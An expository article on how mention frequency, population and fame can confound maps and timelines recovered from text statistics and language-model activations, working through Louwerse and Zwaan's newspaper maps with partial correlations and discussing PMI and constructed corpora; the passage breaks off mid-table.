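# Word frequency, population and fame as confounds in maps and timelines derived from text

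## How frequency, population and fame can enter a map or timeline made from text

Maps and timelines derived from text reconstruct where places are, or when people lived, from statistics about how writers use their names. This works because writers tend to mention neighbouring places in the same passages and among the same other words, and they do the same with people who lived at the same time. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered a rough layout of fifty US cities from three newspapers in this way. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, extracted coordinates and dates of death for tens of thousands of places and historical figures from the internal states of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

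Writers produce far more text about big cities, certain regions and famous people than about other places and people. If the amount of text about a name, here called its salience, affects the statistics, a method that appears to measure location or date may partly be measuring salience.

### From names to vectors

The method first turns each name into a vector, a list of numbers, using co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which lie in different countries but are connected by a bridge, so people write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö". Other pairs of cities share a municipality or suffered the same natural disaster. A single sentence about such a link gives little information, but Liétard and colleagues conjecture that many thousands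 of them together could yield a fairly detailed map.

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, often 300 numbers long, learned from a large body of text. Words that occur among similar neighbours get similar vectors. For a name of several words, *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) averages the vectors of the words. This approach is crude because "Washington" gets the same vector whether the writer meant the capital or the state, and the average for "New York" gives "new" as much weight as "York".

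A language model produces another kind of vector, called an activation. The model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has its own activation, which is a list of numbers. These numbers depend on the preceding text, so the same word can have different activations in different sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark fed each name to the model and kept the activation at the name's last token, by which point the model had processed the whole name. In the Llama-2 models they used, each activation contains 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model.

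### From vectors to a map

A researcher can make a map from the vectors without using any geographic data. The researcher computes how similar each pair of vectors is, and a program then places the names on a plane so that similar names are close together. Louwerse and Zwaan did this with all 1,225 pairs of fifty cities. The procedure doesn't determine which way is north, so the layout can come out rotated or mirrored, and the researcher checks only afterwards whether its axes line up with longitude and latitude.

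The alternative is to use known coordinates to train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method for linguistic properties such as grammar; for latitude, the probe is usually a weighted sum. In an invented example, each vector has only two numbers, one high for names that occur near words about snow and the other high for names near words about palm trees. A probe trained on places of known latitude might start at 40 degrees, add 10 for each unit of snow and subtract 15 for each unit of palms. For a new place with 1 unit of snow and 0.2 of palms, it would predict a latitude of 47 degrees north.

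A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any list of coordinates, so researchers test it on places that were not used to fit it. Liétard and colleagues fitted their probes to a random 80% of their 3,527 cities (the training items) and scored them on the other 20% (the test items).

The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. Say three test places lie at 30, 40 and 50 degrees, and the probe puts them at 34, 40 and 46. The squared errors add up to 32. Guessing the mean, 40, for all three would give a total of 200, so R² is 1 − 32/200, or 0.84. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and predictions worse than the mean score below 0. Putting the same three places at 50, 40 and 30, for example, scores −3.

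*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how a weighted sum can recover a coordinate from word statistics. In its model of co-occurrence, the vectors contain long and short waves along the map or timeline, and the best linear probe adds the available waves to approximate a straight line. With few waves, the approximation loses fine detail. This explanation depends only on co-occurrence, so a map made from text can reflect real geography without relying on salience. It does not establish whether a particular map relied on co-occurrence alone.

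Salience can confound layouts and probes in different ways. In a layout, the axes reflect whatever makes vectors most alike. If frequently mentioned cities have similar vectors simply because they are mentioned often, an axis may sort cities by size. This would usually make the map less accurate. It would make the map look more accurate only if the big cities happened to lie toward one side of the country. A probe gives salience substantial weight only if salience correlates with the coordinate in the training items.

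### Three measures that disagree

Researchers measure salience in three main ways. Mention frequency is how often a name occurs in a body of text. Population is how many people live in a place, so it doesn't apply to mountains or to individual people. Prominence is how well known a place or person is. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the prominence of places by Wikipedia page views, and that of historical figures by the index number of their entries in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. They call the index number an imperfect proxy.

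These measures tend to rise together, with some large exceptions. Louwerse and Zwaan list populations and mentions for all their cities, six of which appear below. The mentions come from samples of mid-1990s articles, about 4.9 million words from the New York Times and 3.9 million from the Los Angeles Times.

| City | Population | Mentions, New York Times | Mentions, Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|---|
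| Las Vegas | 258,295 | 209 | 113 |
| Virginia Beach | 393,069 | 2 | 10 |
| El Paso | 515,342 | 14 | 12 |
| Boston | 574,283 | 1,679 | 237 |
| Washington | 606,900 | 1,563 | 2,404 |
| San Diego | 1,110,549 | 201 | 185 |

Las Vegas is the smallest of the fifty cities, with less than a quarter of San Diego's listed population, yet the New York Times sample mentions it slightly more often. El Paso has twice as many people as Las Vegas but a fifteenth of the mentions. A city's prominence here seems to follow newspaper coverage more than population. When Louwerse and Zwaan asked 28 students in Memphis to estimate the populations, their average estimates were 1.5 million for Las Vegas and 970,000 for San Diego. Psychologists have an explanation for such errors called the recognition heuristic, in which people infer that a city they recognise is large, and they recognise the cities that the news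 mentions.

Mention frequency is also extremely uneven. One sample contains 4,586 mentions of New York and 2 of Virginia Beach. Researchers therefore usually take the logarithm of the count. In base 10, this gives 3.7 for New York and 0.3 for Virginia Beach, and every tenfold difference in mentions becomes a difference of 1.

Name counts can be wrong when a place name has other meanings. A search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, will mostly find the English adverb. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, counted country names instead of place names for this reason. Washington's total in the table presumably includes some mentions of the state. These errors carry over into any later correction, because a correction can remove only the salience that the count captured.

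### What salience can do to a map or timeline

A probe can use salience as a proxy for location or date. For example, the snow-and-palms vector could include a third number that rises with how often the name occurs. If the training items are mostly northern capitals that are mentioned often and southern villages that are mentioned rarely, the probe will give that number a positive weight and place a much-discussed southern city too far north. Real text may have a similar pattern. In an extract of the data used to train the Pythia language models, Godey and colleagues found that country names tended to occur more often the farther north the country lay, though the association fell just short of the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Timelines can have the same problem if writers devote more text to recent people than to ancient ones.

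Salience can also make some items easier to place than others. Virginia Beach's two mentions in the New York Times sample come from at most two paragraphs, so its vector depends heavily on what else those paragraphs were about, while Boston's vector draws on 1,679 mentions. Scarce text makes a city's position uncertain but does not push it in any particular direction. Larger errors for obscure towns therefore do not show that the probe is measuring salience instead of location.

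Researchers also introduce salience when they choose the items, before they compute any vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only world places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, and the city list of Liétard and colleagues starts at 100,000 inhabitants. An R² from such a list describes the better-known part of the world. For people, Gurnee and Tegmark kept the 350 most famous who died in each decade. This rule admits minor figures from decades with few recorded deaths but only more famous people from decades with many, so it can by itself link fame to date in the dataset, even if the two are unrelated outside it.

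Location itself can determine how often a place is mentioned. The New York Times sample is only about a quarter larger than the Los Angeles Times sample but mentions Boston seven times as often, probably because Boston is close to New York. Gurnee and Tegmark warn of a similar effect on a world scale. Their places come from English Wikipedia and so lean toward English-speaking countries. They noticed, for example, that the United Kingdom supplied many more railway stations than any other country. The amount of English text about a village depends partly on which country it is in.

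### What "confound" means for a probe

In medicine and the social sciences, confounding is usually defined in terms of causes. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains it as a bias that can arise when an exposure and an outcome share a common cause that nobody has controlled for. But VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) point out in *On the definition of a confounder* that the causal literature had a clear formal definition of confounding but not of a confounder.

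Probing raises a different worry, because a successful prediction does not show which part of the vector produced it. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) describes the same ambiguity in brain imaging, where researchers train decoders on brain scans and cannot be sure which source of information a decoder is using. In probing, a confound is a second signal that a probe could read from the vector and that also predicts the location or date. It need not be a common cause; newspaper coverage, for example, does not determine a city's latitude.

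This definition has two parts, and researchers can test each separately. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tested both parts for two suspected confounds, participants' sex and recruitment site, by checking whether the brain data predicted them and whether they predicted drinking. For a map, the equivalent tests are whether the vectors predict mention frequency and whether mention frequency predicts latitude. If either prediction fails, mention frequency cannot stand in for latitude, though it may still affect accuracy or the choice of items.

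### Why removing salience can also remove geography

If both answers are yes, the obvious remedy is to remove salience from the vectors and check whether the map remains. But this can also remove some of the effect of location, because location partly determines salience. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* distinguishes a confounder from a mediator, a variable on the causal path between two others. Coverage can be a mediator here, since a town's location affects how much English text exists about it, and the amount of text affects the vector.

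Subtracting the effect of mention frequency from the vectors can also remove real evidence of location. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a collection contains only British and Bolivian towns, and that every British town has a thousand mentions and every Bolivian town ten. Mention frequency then separates the two countries perfectly, but so do words that have nothing to do with frequency, such as "Thames" and "Andes". If the researcher subtracts everything that mention frequency predicts from the vectors, the whole difference between the average British vector and the average Bolivian one disappears, including the part that came from those words. A linear probe can no longer tell the countries apart, even though the original vectors contained good evidence of where the towns were.

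Barenholtz produced a loss of this kind on real data, using country membership instead of salience. Removing from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear model could predict from each place's country reduced the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to 0.01 or less with a new probe. This drop is unsurprising, since nearly all the variation in these places' latitude and longitude is between countries. The remaining vectors still contained geographic information, and the new probe's predictions correlated with the true positions within countries at about 0.5.

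Mention frequency is a far weaker guide to location than a country label, so removing it should normally lower R² much less. The result is still hard to interpret. If R² drops, the drop combines the contribution of salience with that of any regional information removed along with it. If R² hardly changes, the map did not depend on the part of salience that the researcher measured, and how reassuring that is depends on how good the measure was.

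## Fifty US cities in three newspapers: what partial correlation can show

Louwerse and Zwaan did not correct their maps for mention frequency, but they printed the coordinates, population and mention counts of all fifty cities. Those tables are enough to calculate the most that mention frequency could have contributed.

### From paragraphs to a map

Their text came from the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. The Wall Street Journal sample was the smallest, at about 3 million words. They split each sample into paragraphs and dropped any paragraph under 100 words, because short paragraphs give little context.

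Latent semantic analysis compares the words that surround each city, so two cities can come out as similar without ever sharing a paragraph. Counting shared paragraphs would not have worked on samples of this size, in which even Memphis and Nashville, which are in the same state, might never appear together. Landauer and Dumais (1997) proposed latent semantic analysis in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* as a theory of how people acquire knowledge. The method starts with a table of word counts that has a row for every word and a column for every paragraph (53,263 by 35,299 for the New York Times). Two weights adjust these counts. One takes the logarithm, so that a word's tenth occurrence in a paragraph adds less than its first, and the other reduces the influence of words that occur evenly across paragraphs. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of compressing a table, then replaces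 each word's 35,299 numbers with a vector of 300 that preserves the main patterns.

Louwerse and Zwaan compared each pair of cities by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their length. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so using the cosine removes this effect of mention frequency, but not any effect on direction.

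Multidimensional scaling turns the cosines into a map by moving the cities around on a plane until the distances between them match their differences as closely as possible. Louwerse and Zwaan's software calculated those differences as Euclidean distances from the cosines, which appears to mean that it compared each city's whole list of fifty cosines with every other city's list. Mention frequency can therefore affect the map. If rarely mentioned cities have low cosines with nearly every other city, their lists look alike, and the program will put them close together wherever they really are.

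The two-dimensional maps accounted for only 62% of the variance in the differences between cities for the Wall Street Journal, 51% for the New York Times and 52% for the Los Angeles Times. The first axis of all three maps still correlated with longitude, and the second with latitude.

| Correlation | Wall Street Journal | New York Times | Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis and longitude | 0.607 | 0.286 | 0.324 |
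| Second axis and latitude | 0.322 | 0.403 | 0.437 |
| Whole map and real map | 0.529 | 0.277 | 0.427 |
| Mentions and population | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.612 |

The third row comes from bidimensional regression, which shifts, turns and stretches the whole text map to fit the real one, then measures how well the cities line up.

The maps are only modestly accurate. The squared longitude correlations give 37% of the variance for the Wall Street Journal, 8% for the New York Times and 10% for the Los Angeles Times. With fifty cities, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, and the New York Times only just reaches it. More text did not produce a better map, since the Wall Street Journal sample was the smallest and placed the cities best from east to west.

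Louwerse and Zwaan worried instead about newspaper format. Articles usually open with a city and its state, so the word "Tennessee" might be all that connects Memphis with Nashville. They drew another map from a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. Its axes correlated 0.36 with longitude and 0.32 with latitude, so datelines are probably not the whole explanation. But this map is also the most vulnerable to differences in mention frequency, because it used raw counts, and New York will occur near almost any city more often than Virginia Beach does. Pointwise mutual information, a common remedy, compares each count with the count expected by chance from the two names' separate frequencies. Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013) recount in *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language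 Statistics* that Louwerse and other colleagues later drew similar maps from Arabic, Chinese and Tolkien's novels.

### Splitting the cities by mention frequency

Louwerse and Zwaan reasoned that a city with many mentions has more context, which could make its estimated position either more precise or less precise. Their only check on frequency was to split the cities into three groups and run the bidimensional regression on each.

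| Mention frequency | New York Times | Wall Street Journal | Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.239 (33 cities) | 0.493 (40 cities) | 0.204 (37 cities) |
| Medium | 0.267 (10 cities) | 0.632 (5 cities) | 0.579 (10 cities) |
| High | 0.587 (7 cities) | 0.657 (5 cities) | 0.407 (5 cities) |

The Los Angeles Times groups add up to 52 cities rather than 50, so at least one of the group sizes must be wrong. Louwerse and Zwaan concluded that infrequently mentioned cities have lower correlations, and in every newspaper the correlation is higher for the high-frequency group than for the low-frequency group.

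Bidimensional regression inflates the correlation for small groups. With two cities the match is always perfect, because the procedure can turn and stretch any pair of points to lie on any other pair. The inflation shrinks as cities are added but doesn't vanish. In the simplest version of the method, a random layout of n cities has an average squared correlation of 1/(n − 1). That is a correlation of about 0.50 for five cities, 0.41 for seven and 0.33 for ten, compared with less than 0.18 for the low groups.

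By that standard, the high group in the Los Angeles Times and the medium group in the New York Times did worse than chance. The highest value in the table is 0.657, for the five cities that the Wall Street Journal mentions most, but a random layout of five cities would equal or beat it nearly one time in five. Only the medium group in the Los Angeles Times clearly exceeds chance. A random layout would do as well about one time in 26, and this is one of six small groups. The split therefore can't show that frequent mention improves a city's position.

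The low groups are large enough to be more informative. The forty cities that the Wall Street Journal mentions least reach 0.493, which a random layout would almost never do, so the success of that map doesn't depend on a few famous cities. Random layouts would match the low group's score about one time in six for the New York Times and more than one time in five for the Los Angeles Times, so the correlations give little evidence that most of the cities in those two newspapers are placed correctly.

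Louwerse and Zwaan also drew ten random samples of cities from the Wall Street Journal map to show that the result was not a coincidence produced by a few cities. The samples had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.529 for all fifty cities. The same inflation probably explains the difference, since there is no reason for part of a map to be more accurate on average than the whole.

### Mentions, population and the recognition heuristic

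Louwerse and Zwaan also hypothesized that newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones. The last row of the first table supports this, with correlations between 0.612 and 0.847. Much of the effect comes from New York, which has more than twice the population of Los Angeles and, in the New York Times, almost five times the mentions. Without New York, the New York Times correlation drops from 0.839 to 0.40, so population is only a loose guide to coverage among the other 49 cities.

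They took an interest in population because of the recognition heuristic. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), define it as the rule that someone who recognises only one of two things should infer that it is higher on whatever scale is at issue. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half did not recognise San Antonio. In a proper experiment, 22 students in Chicago compared pairs of German cities. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average.

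The rule works only where recognition correlates with size. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the newspaper a mediator because it connects the two, and they describe its role with two correlations. The ecological correlation is between the unknown quantity (here population) and newspaper mentions. The surrogate correlation is between those mentions and recognition.

The correlations between mentions and population in the three newspapers are ecological correlations. For the link between mentions and people's beliefs, Louwerse and Zwaan had the students' population estimates, which correlated 0.507 with the real populations but between 0.667 and 0.687 with newspaper mentions. The heuristic applies only when people fail to recognise one of the cities, and American students have presumably heard of nearly all fifty, so these figures don't strictly test it. They do fit the idea that people get their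 beliefs about a city's size from coverage. Partial correlation can test that idea more directly.

### How partial correlation works

Suppose that two variables both depend to some degree on a third. The partial correlation between them is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each the part that a straight-line regression on the third predicts. Computing it takes only the three ordinary correlations. If a is the correlation between the two variables of interest, and b and c are their correlations with the third, then

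partial correlation = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

The product bc is the correlation the two variables would have if the third were their only connection. The denominator rescales the remainder, because each variable varies less once the effect of the third is removed.

All three correlations are available for the students. In the New York Times figures, a is 0.507 (estimates and population), b is 0.839 (population and mentions) and c is 0.685 (estimates and mentions). The product bc is 0.575, which is larger than a, so the partial correlation between estimates and population, controlling for mentions, is negative, at −0.17. It is −0.15 with the Wall Street Journal's mentions and 0.15 with those of the Los Angeles Times. With fifty cities, none of these differs reliably from zero. The estimates therefore give no clear sign that the students knew more about population than newspaper coverage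 could have taught them. Estimates and mentions, however, still correlate at 0.52 to 0.55 after controlling for population. New York disproportionately affects all of these figures, so they describe the other cities less well than they seem to.

The same formula should be able to show whether mention frequency explains the map. Let a be the correlation between the map's first axis and longitude, b the correlation between mention frequency and longitude, and c the correlation between the axis and mention frequency. Louwerse and Zwaan reported a, and b can be calculated from their tables. But c is missing because it depends on each city's position on the map, and they plotted those positions only for the Wall Street Journal, without giving the coordinates.

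### Mention frequency and longitude

The correlations below are between the logarithm of each city's mentions and its longitude in degrees west. They are calculated from the values that Louwerse and Zwaan printed, but do not appear in their paper.

| Log mentions and degrees west | New York Times | Wall Street Journal | Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty cities | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
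| Without Honolulu | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| Without Virginia Beach | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.29 |

These newspapers tend to mention a city less the farther west it lies. This is unsurprising for the two published in New York, but the Los Angeles Times sample has the same tendency. It mentions Washington (2,404 times) and New York (1,844) far more often than Los Angeles (948).

Leaving out either Honolulu or Virginia Beach changes the New York Times figure by about a tenth. Honolulu is 35 degrees farther west than Portland, the next most westerly city, and alone contributes 22% of the variance in longitude. The New York Times sample mentions it only 11 times, so it strengthens the association between western location and obscurity. Virginia Beach weakens that association because it is far to the east and almost absent from the news.

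Mention frequency weakly predicts longitude, so it meets one of the two conditions for a confound. The other condition is that it also correlates with the map's axis, but that correlation, c, is missing.

### The worst case

Even without knowing c, we can find the lowest value that the partial correlation could take by trying different values of c. This is easier if longitude is measured toward the east, which makes b positive (0.30 for the New York Times, 0.33 for the Wall Street Journal and 0.25 for the Los Angeles Times), and if the map's axis points the same way, which makes a positive too.

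| Axis and log mentions (c) | New York Times | Wall Street Journal | Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.23 |

If the axis is uncorrelated with mentions, correcting for them slightly raises its correlation with longitude, because the correction removes variation in longitude that is unrelated to the axis. As c grows, the corrected correlation falls, but for the Wall Street Journal it then rises again. This happens because an axis that correlates 0.9 with mentions has little variation left after the correction. If that axis still correlates 0.607 with longitude, far more than mentions do, the remaining variation must follow longitude closely.

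The turning point gives the worst case. The slope of the partial correlation, as c changes, has the same sign as ac − b. The partial correlation therefore falls until c reaches b/a and rises afterwards. Putting c = b/a into the formula gives the minimum:

lowest partial correlation = √((a² − b²) / (1 − b²))

This holds only when a is larger than b. If a is smaller, b/a is more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the partial correlation never turns upward. It reaches zero at c = a/b and is negative beyond that.

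For the Wall Street Journal, a is 0.607 and b is 0.33, so the partial correlation cannot be lower than 0.54, whatever c is. Mention frequency, measured this way, explains very little of that result. For the Los Angeles Times, the minimum is 0.21. For the New York Times, b (0.30) is slightly larger than a (0.286), so the partial correlation could fall to zero.

That would happen only if the east–west axis correlated about 0.95 with mentions, which would make it practically a ranking of cities by coverage. A much smaller correlation would make the result inconclusive, however. If c were 0.1, the New York Times partial correlation would be 0.27, which is below the threshold for significance. The Los Angeles Times partial correlation would fall below the threshold at a c of about 0.25.

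The worst-case results are better for latitude. Mentions increase somewhat toward the north, and in the same tables the correlation between log mentions and latitude is 0.25 for the New York Times, 0.24 for the Wall Street Journal and 0.13 for the Los Angeles Times. The second axis of the map must therefore have a partial correlation with latitude of at least 0.32, 0.22 and 0.42, respectively. So even in the worst case, each newspaper has at least one axis that remains significantly correlated with real geography, namely longitude for the Wall Street Journal and latitude for the other two.

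Population is a weaker confound than mention frequency. The logarithm of a city's population has a correlation of −0.21 with its longitude in degrees west. Correcting for population alone could lower the longitude correlations no further than 0.58 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.25 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.20 for the New York Times.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect. The correction, like any that removes salience, may also remove some of the effect of location, and all of that loss counts against the map in the bound.

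### What the correction cannot reach

Partial correlation removes only straight-line effects. If the program had put very famous and very obscure cities at one end of an axis and moderately famous ones at the other, c could be close to zero even though mentions shaped the whole map. This pattern would produce a correlation with longitude only if the moderately famous cities also lay mostly to the east or mostly to the west. Correcting for log mentions would not remove that correlation, but a regression with a curved term could.

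The bound also depends on Honolulu, which is included in the value of a (0.607 for the Wall Street Journal). A city so far from the rest can raise or lower a correlation substantially, depending on where the map puts it. Louwerse and Zwaan did not report the correlation for the other 49 cities, so the published figures are not enough to recompute the minimum without Honolulu.

The mention counts are also noisy because place names have other meanings. "Phoenix" can also mean a mythical bird or a basketball team, and "Arlington", here the city in Texas, is also the site of the national cemetery in Virginia. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of these errors. If half of the New York Times mentions of Washington referred to the state or to George Washington, correcting the count would change the correlation with degrees west only from −0.30 to −0.29.

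Noise across all fifty counts matters more because it weakens the measured correlation between mention frequency and longitude, so the correction removes too little. A standard adjustment divides b by the square root of the share of variance that is genuine. If only half the variance in the Wall Street Journal's log counts reflected real differences in coverage, b would rise from 0.33 to 0.47 and the worst case would fall from 0.54 to 0.43, so the result would hold even with quite poor counts. The New York Times and Los Angeles Times longitude results don't have that much room for error.

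We can't be sure whose coverage the counts measure. *North American News Text Corpus* (Graff, 1995) describes a collection with the same three newspapers and nearly the same dates. Its Los Angeles Times material comes from a joint news service with the Washington Post and includes some articles from the Baltimore Sun and other newspapers. Its New York Times material includes articles from the Boston Globe. Louwerse and Zwaan do not name their source, but if they used this collection, several strange numbers make sense. Washington would lead the Los Angeles Times counts because many of the articles came from Washington. The Sun articles could explain why Baltimore has 195 mentions in the Los Angeles Times sample and 191 in the larger New York Times sample. Boston's high count in the New York Times sample may be partly due to the Globe articles, as well as to the city's nearness to New York.

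The source also affects a finding about regional bias. Louwerse and Zwaan found that location estimates based on a newspaper's text were less accurate for cities in its own part of the country. The Los Angeles Times text gave larger errors than the text of the two New York newspapers for cities in the West, and smaller errors for cities in the Northeast and Midwest. Newspapers presumably mention nearby cities more often, so this seems to conflict with Louwerse and Zwaan's conclusion that more mentions make a city easier to place. If much of the "Los Angeles" text came from Washington, however, the comparison was not really between a western newspaper and two eastern ones, so the finding is hard to interpret.

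Finally, the correction handles one confound at a time. It extends to several if b becomes the multiple correlation, which is the correlation between longitude and its best prediction from all the confounds together. But that number cannot fall as confounds are added, and once it passes 0.607, even the Wall Street Journal result could vanish.

One possible confound, unrelated to salience, is that some city names share a word. Louwerse and Zwaan report a cosine of 0.88 between New York and New Orleans, and 0.54 between New York and "new book", because the word "new" contributes to all three. Four of the fifty city names begin with "San", and three of those cities are in California. If "San" has the same effect as "new", the map may group these cities in the west partly because of their names, and correcting for how often newspapers mention them would not remove that effect.

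## Removing frequency before the map is drawn: normalized counts and constructed corpora

Partial correlation corrects for mention frequency after researchers draw the map. Before drawing it, they can also adjust the co-occurrence counts, or write the text themselves to control how often each name occurs.

### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count of how often two cities appear together depends on how often writers mention each city, as well as on any connection between the two. In *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017) measured how closely the top 100 US cities were related by counting the articles that named both cities in a pair. This count suits a study of which cities appear in the news together, but it is a poor guide to distance, because two cities that each appear in thousands of articles will share some of them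 by chance.

Suppose a collection has a million paragraphs, and New York appears in 20,000 of them, Los Angeles in 10,000, Mesa, Arizona, in 100, and neighbouring Tempe in 50.

| Pair | Shared paragraphs | Expected by chance | Ratio | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Los Angeles | 400 | 200 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Mesa and New York | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Mesa and Tempe | 2 | 0.005 | 400 | 8.6 |

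By raw counts, New York and Los Angeles are the closest pair, and Mesa is closer to New York than to Tempe. But New York appears in 2% of all paragraphs, so about 2 of the 100 paragraphs that mention Mesa would also mention New York even if the names were placed at random. Dividing each pair's count by the number expected by chance makes Mesa and Tempe the closest pair by a wide margin.

The last column is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

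PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

Here P(x) is the share of paragraphs that mention x, and P(x, y) is the share that mention both x and y. A PMI of 0 means the names occur together as often as chance predicts, and each additional unit doubles how often they occur together relative to chance. In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Recchia and Louwerse (2014) give the example of "horse", which occurs more often with "the" than with "saddle" but can still have a higher PMI with "saddle", because "saddle" is a much rarer word.

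*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* assumes that the probability of two names occurring together is P(x) × P(y) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the distance between the places. Under this assumption, dividing by P(x) × P(y) removes mention frequency completely and leaves only the distance factor. The paper also builds on a result that common static embeddings learn their vectors from a table of values close to PMI, so in theory a map made from such embeddings already corrects for frequency.

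PMI is unreliable for rare names. If the sample had missed one of the two paragraphs that mention Mesa and Tempe together, their PMI would drop from 8.6 to 7.6. If it had missed both, their PMI would be minus infinity, or zero under positive PMI, a common variant that replaces all negative values with zero. Losing two paragraphs would hardly change the value for New York and Los Angeles.

PMI also has a lower ceiling for frequent names. Even if every paragraph about Tempe mentioned New York, their PMI would be only 5.6, whereas Mesa and Tempe could reach 13.3. Pairs of obscure places therefore tend to get the highest values, so mention frequency can still affect the map, but in the opposite direction. The symmetry paper's table limits this effect because its entries, 2(ratio − 1)/(ratio + 1), cannot exceed 2. New York and Los Angeles would get 0.67, and Mesa and Tempe 1.99.

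### Locating fifty cities from their neighbours

Recchia and Louwerse began by redrawing the 2009 newspaper maps. They took the three newspapers from the collection that Graff describes, which makes it more likely that Louwerse and Zwaan had used the same collection. They kept latent semantic analysis but varied the minimum document length, the amount of text and the number of dimensions, one at a time. Leaving out the shortest documents helped most. The average correlation between the text maps and the real one ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the minimum length. With the best settings, the correlation exceeded 0.6 for all three newspapers, compared with 0.28 to 0.53 in 2009.

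None of these settings corrects for mention frequency, so a map can improve greatly while its exposure to frequency stays the same. The improvement is also somewhat overstated, because Recchia and Louwerse picked the best settings by their scores on the same fifty cities. They also used a version of bidimensional regression that can stretch a map by different amounts in different directions, which can only raise the correlation. The 2009 study appears to have used a stricter version.

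They then treated each city in turn as unknown and fixed the other 49 at their true coordinates. This raised the best average correlation only from 0.66 to 0.68, but it made the results much less sensitive to the settings. The average was now at least 0.63 for every minimum document length.

One step in this procedure partly corrects for frequency, though Recchia and Louwerse don't present it as a correction. Before placing the unknown city, they rescaled its distances from the other cities to a typical average and spread. If an obscure city has low cosines with every other city, rescaling removes that overall difference. Rescaling doesn't stop famous cities from having high cosines with every other city. They didn't report how much the rescaling contributed.

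Their most accurate map used PMI. They collected 1,283 US places with at least 20,000 inhabitants and known coordinates, leaving out names shared by two places or listed as English words in the official Scrabble dictionary. The text was Google's collection of four- and five-word sequences, drawn from roughly a terabyte of web text. For each of the fifty cities, they took up to twenty places with the highest PMI and found the city closest to the whole group. They discarded any place more than 600 miles from that city and averaged the latitudes and longitudes of the rest.

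The correlations with the true map ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the number of neighbours. The average error was smallest with ten neighbours. PMI may work well here partly because it favours rare names. Writers probably mention a small suburb mostly alongside the big city next to it, so a list of obscure neighbours is a good guide to where a big city is.

However, the correction applies only to the neighbours. When a program ranks the possible neighbours of Boston, P(Boston) is the same for all of them, so it cannot change the order. Dividing by a neighbour's frequency stops a much-mentioned place from appearing on every city's list, but it does not adjust for how often each of the fifty cities is mentioned. Differences in that frequency could still make some cities easier to place than others.

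The high correlation also doesn't show how much the frequency correction helped. Recchia and Louwerse caution that this map used far more text than their newspaper maps and far more information about true locations, and they present it only as proof that accurate placement is possible. The amount of text was probably not enough by itself, since the 2009 web map apparently came from the same Google collection but was much less accurate. That map used raw counts instead of PMI and had no true coordinates, and either difference could explain its lower accuracy. True coordinates help because, with 1,283 known places, finding a few suburbs of Los Angeles on a list is almost enough to locate a place. Repeating the procedure with raw counts would separate the two explanations, but Recchia and Louwerse report no such test.

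### A corpus with equal mentions

In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020) generated text so that they could control the counts. They suspected that earlier maps had worked because writers mention nearby cities together more often, and they wanted to know whether the maps would still work without that tendency.

They drew three maps of twenty imaginary cities, named A to T, placing the cities at random in one, in clusters in another and in a circle in the third. For every pair of cities, they wrote one statement in each direction, such as "A north_of B" and "B south_of A". In a second set of statements, they recorded only whether the two cities were near or far, with "near" meaning closer together than the average pair. Each set had 380 possible statements per map, and each corpus contained 10,000 statements drawn from one set.

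Uniform corpora contained every statement equally often, about 26 times. Every city therefore had about 1,000 mentions, and every pair occurred together about 53 times. In the distance-based corpora, statements about close pairs were more common. (The formula printed in the paper favours distant pairs, but the text says the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.)

Avery and colleagues then made maps with four standard methods: latent semantic analysis, positive PMI, and two ways of learning static embeddings (CBOW and GloVe). The table gives the lowest and highest correlations with the original maps across three maps and two sets of statements. The last row covers a fifth method, which they tested in a second study.

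| Method | Uniform corpora | Distance-based corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| CBOW | 0.11 to 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
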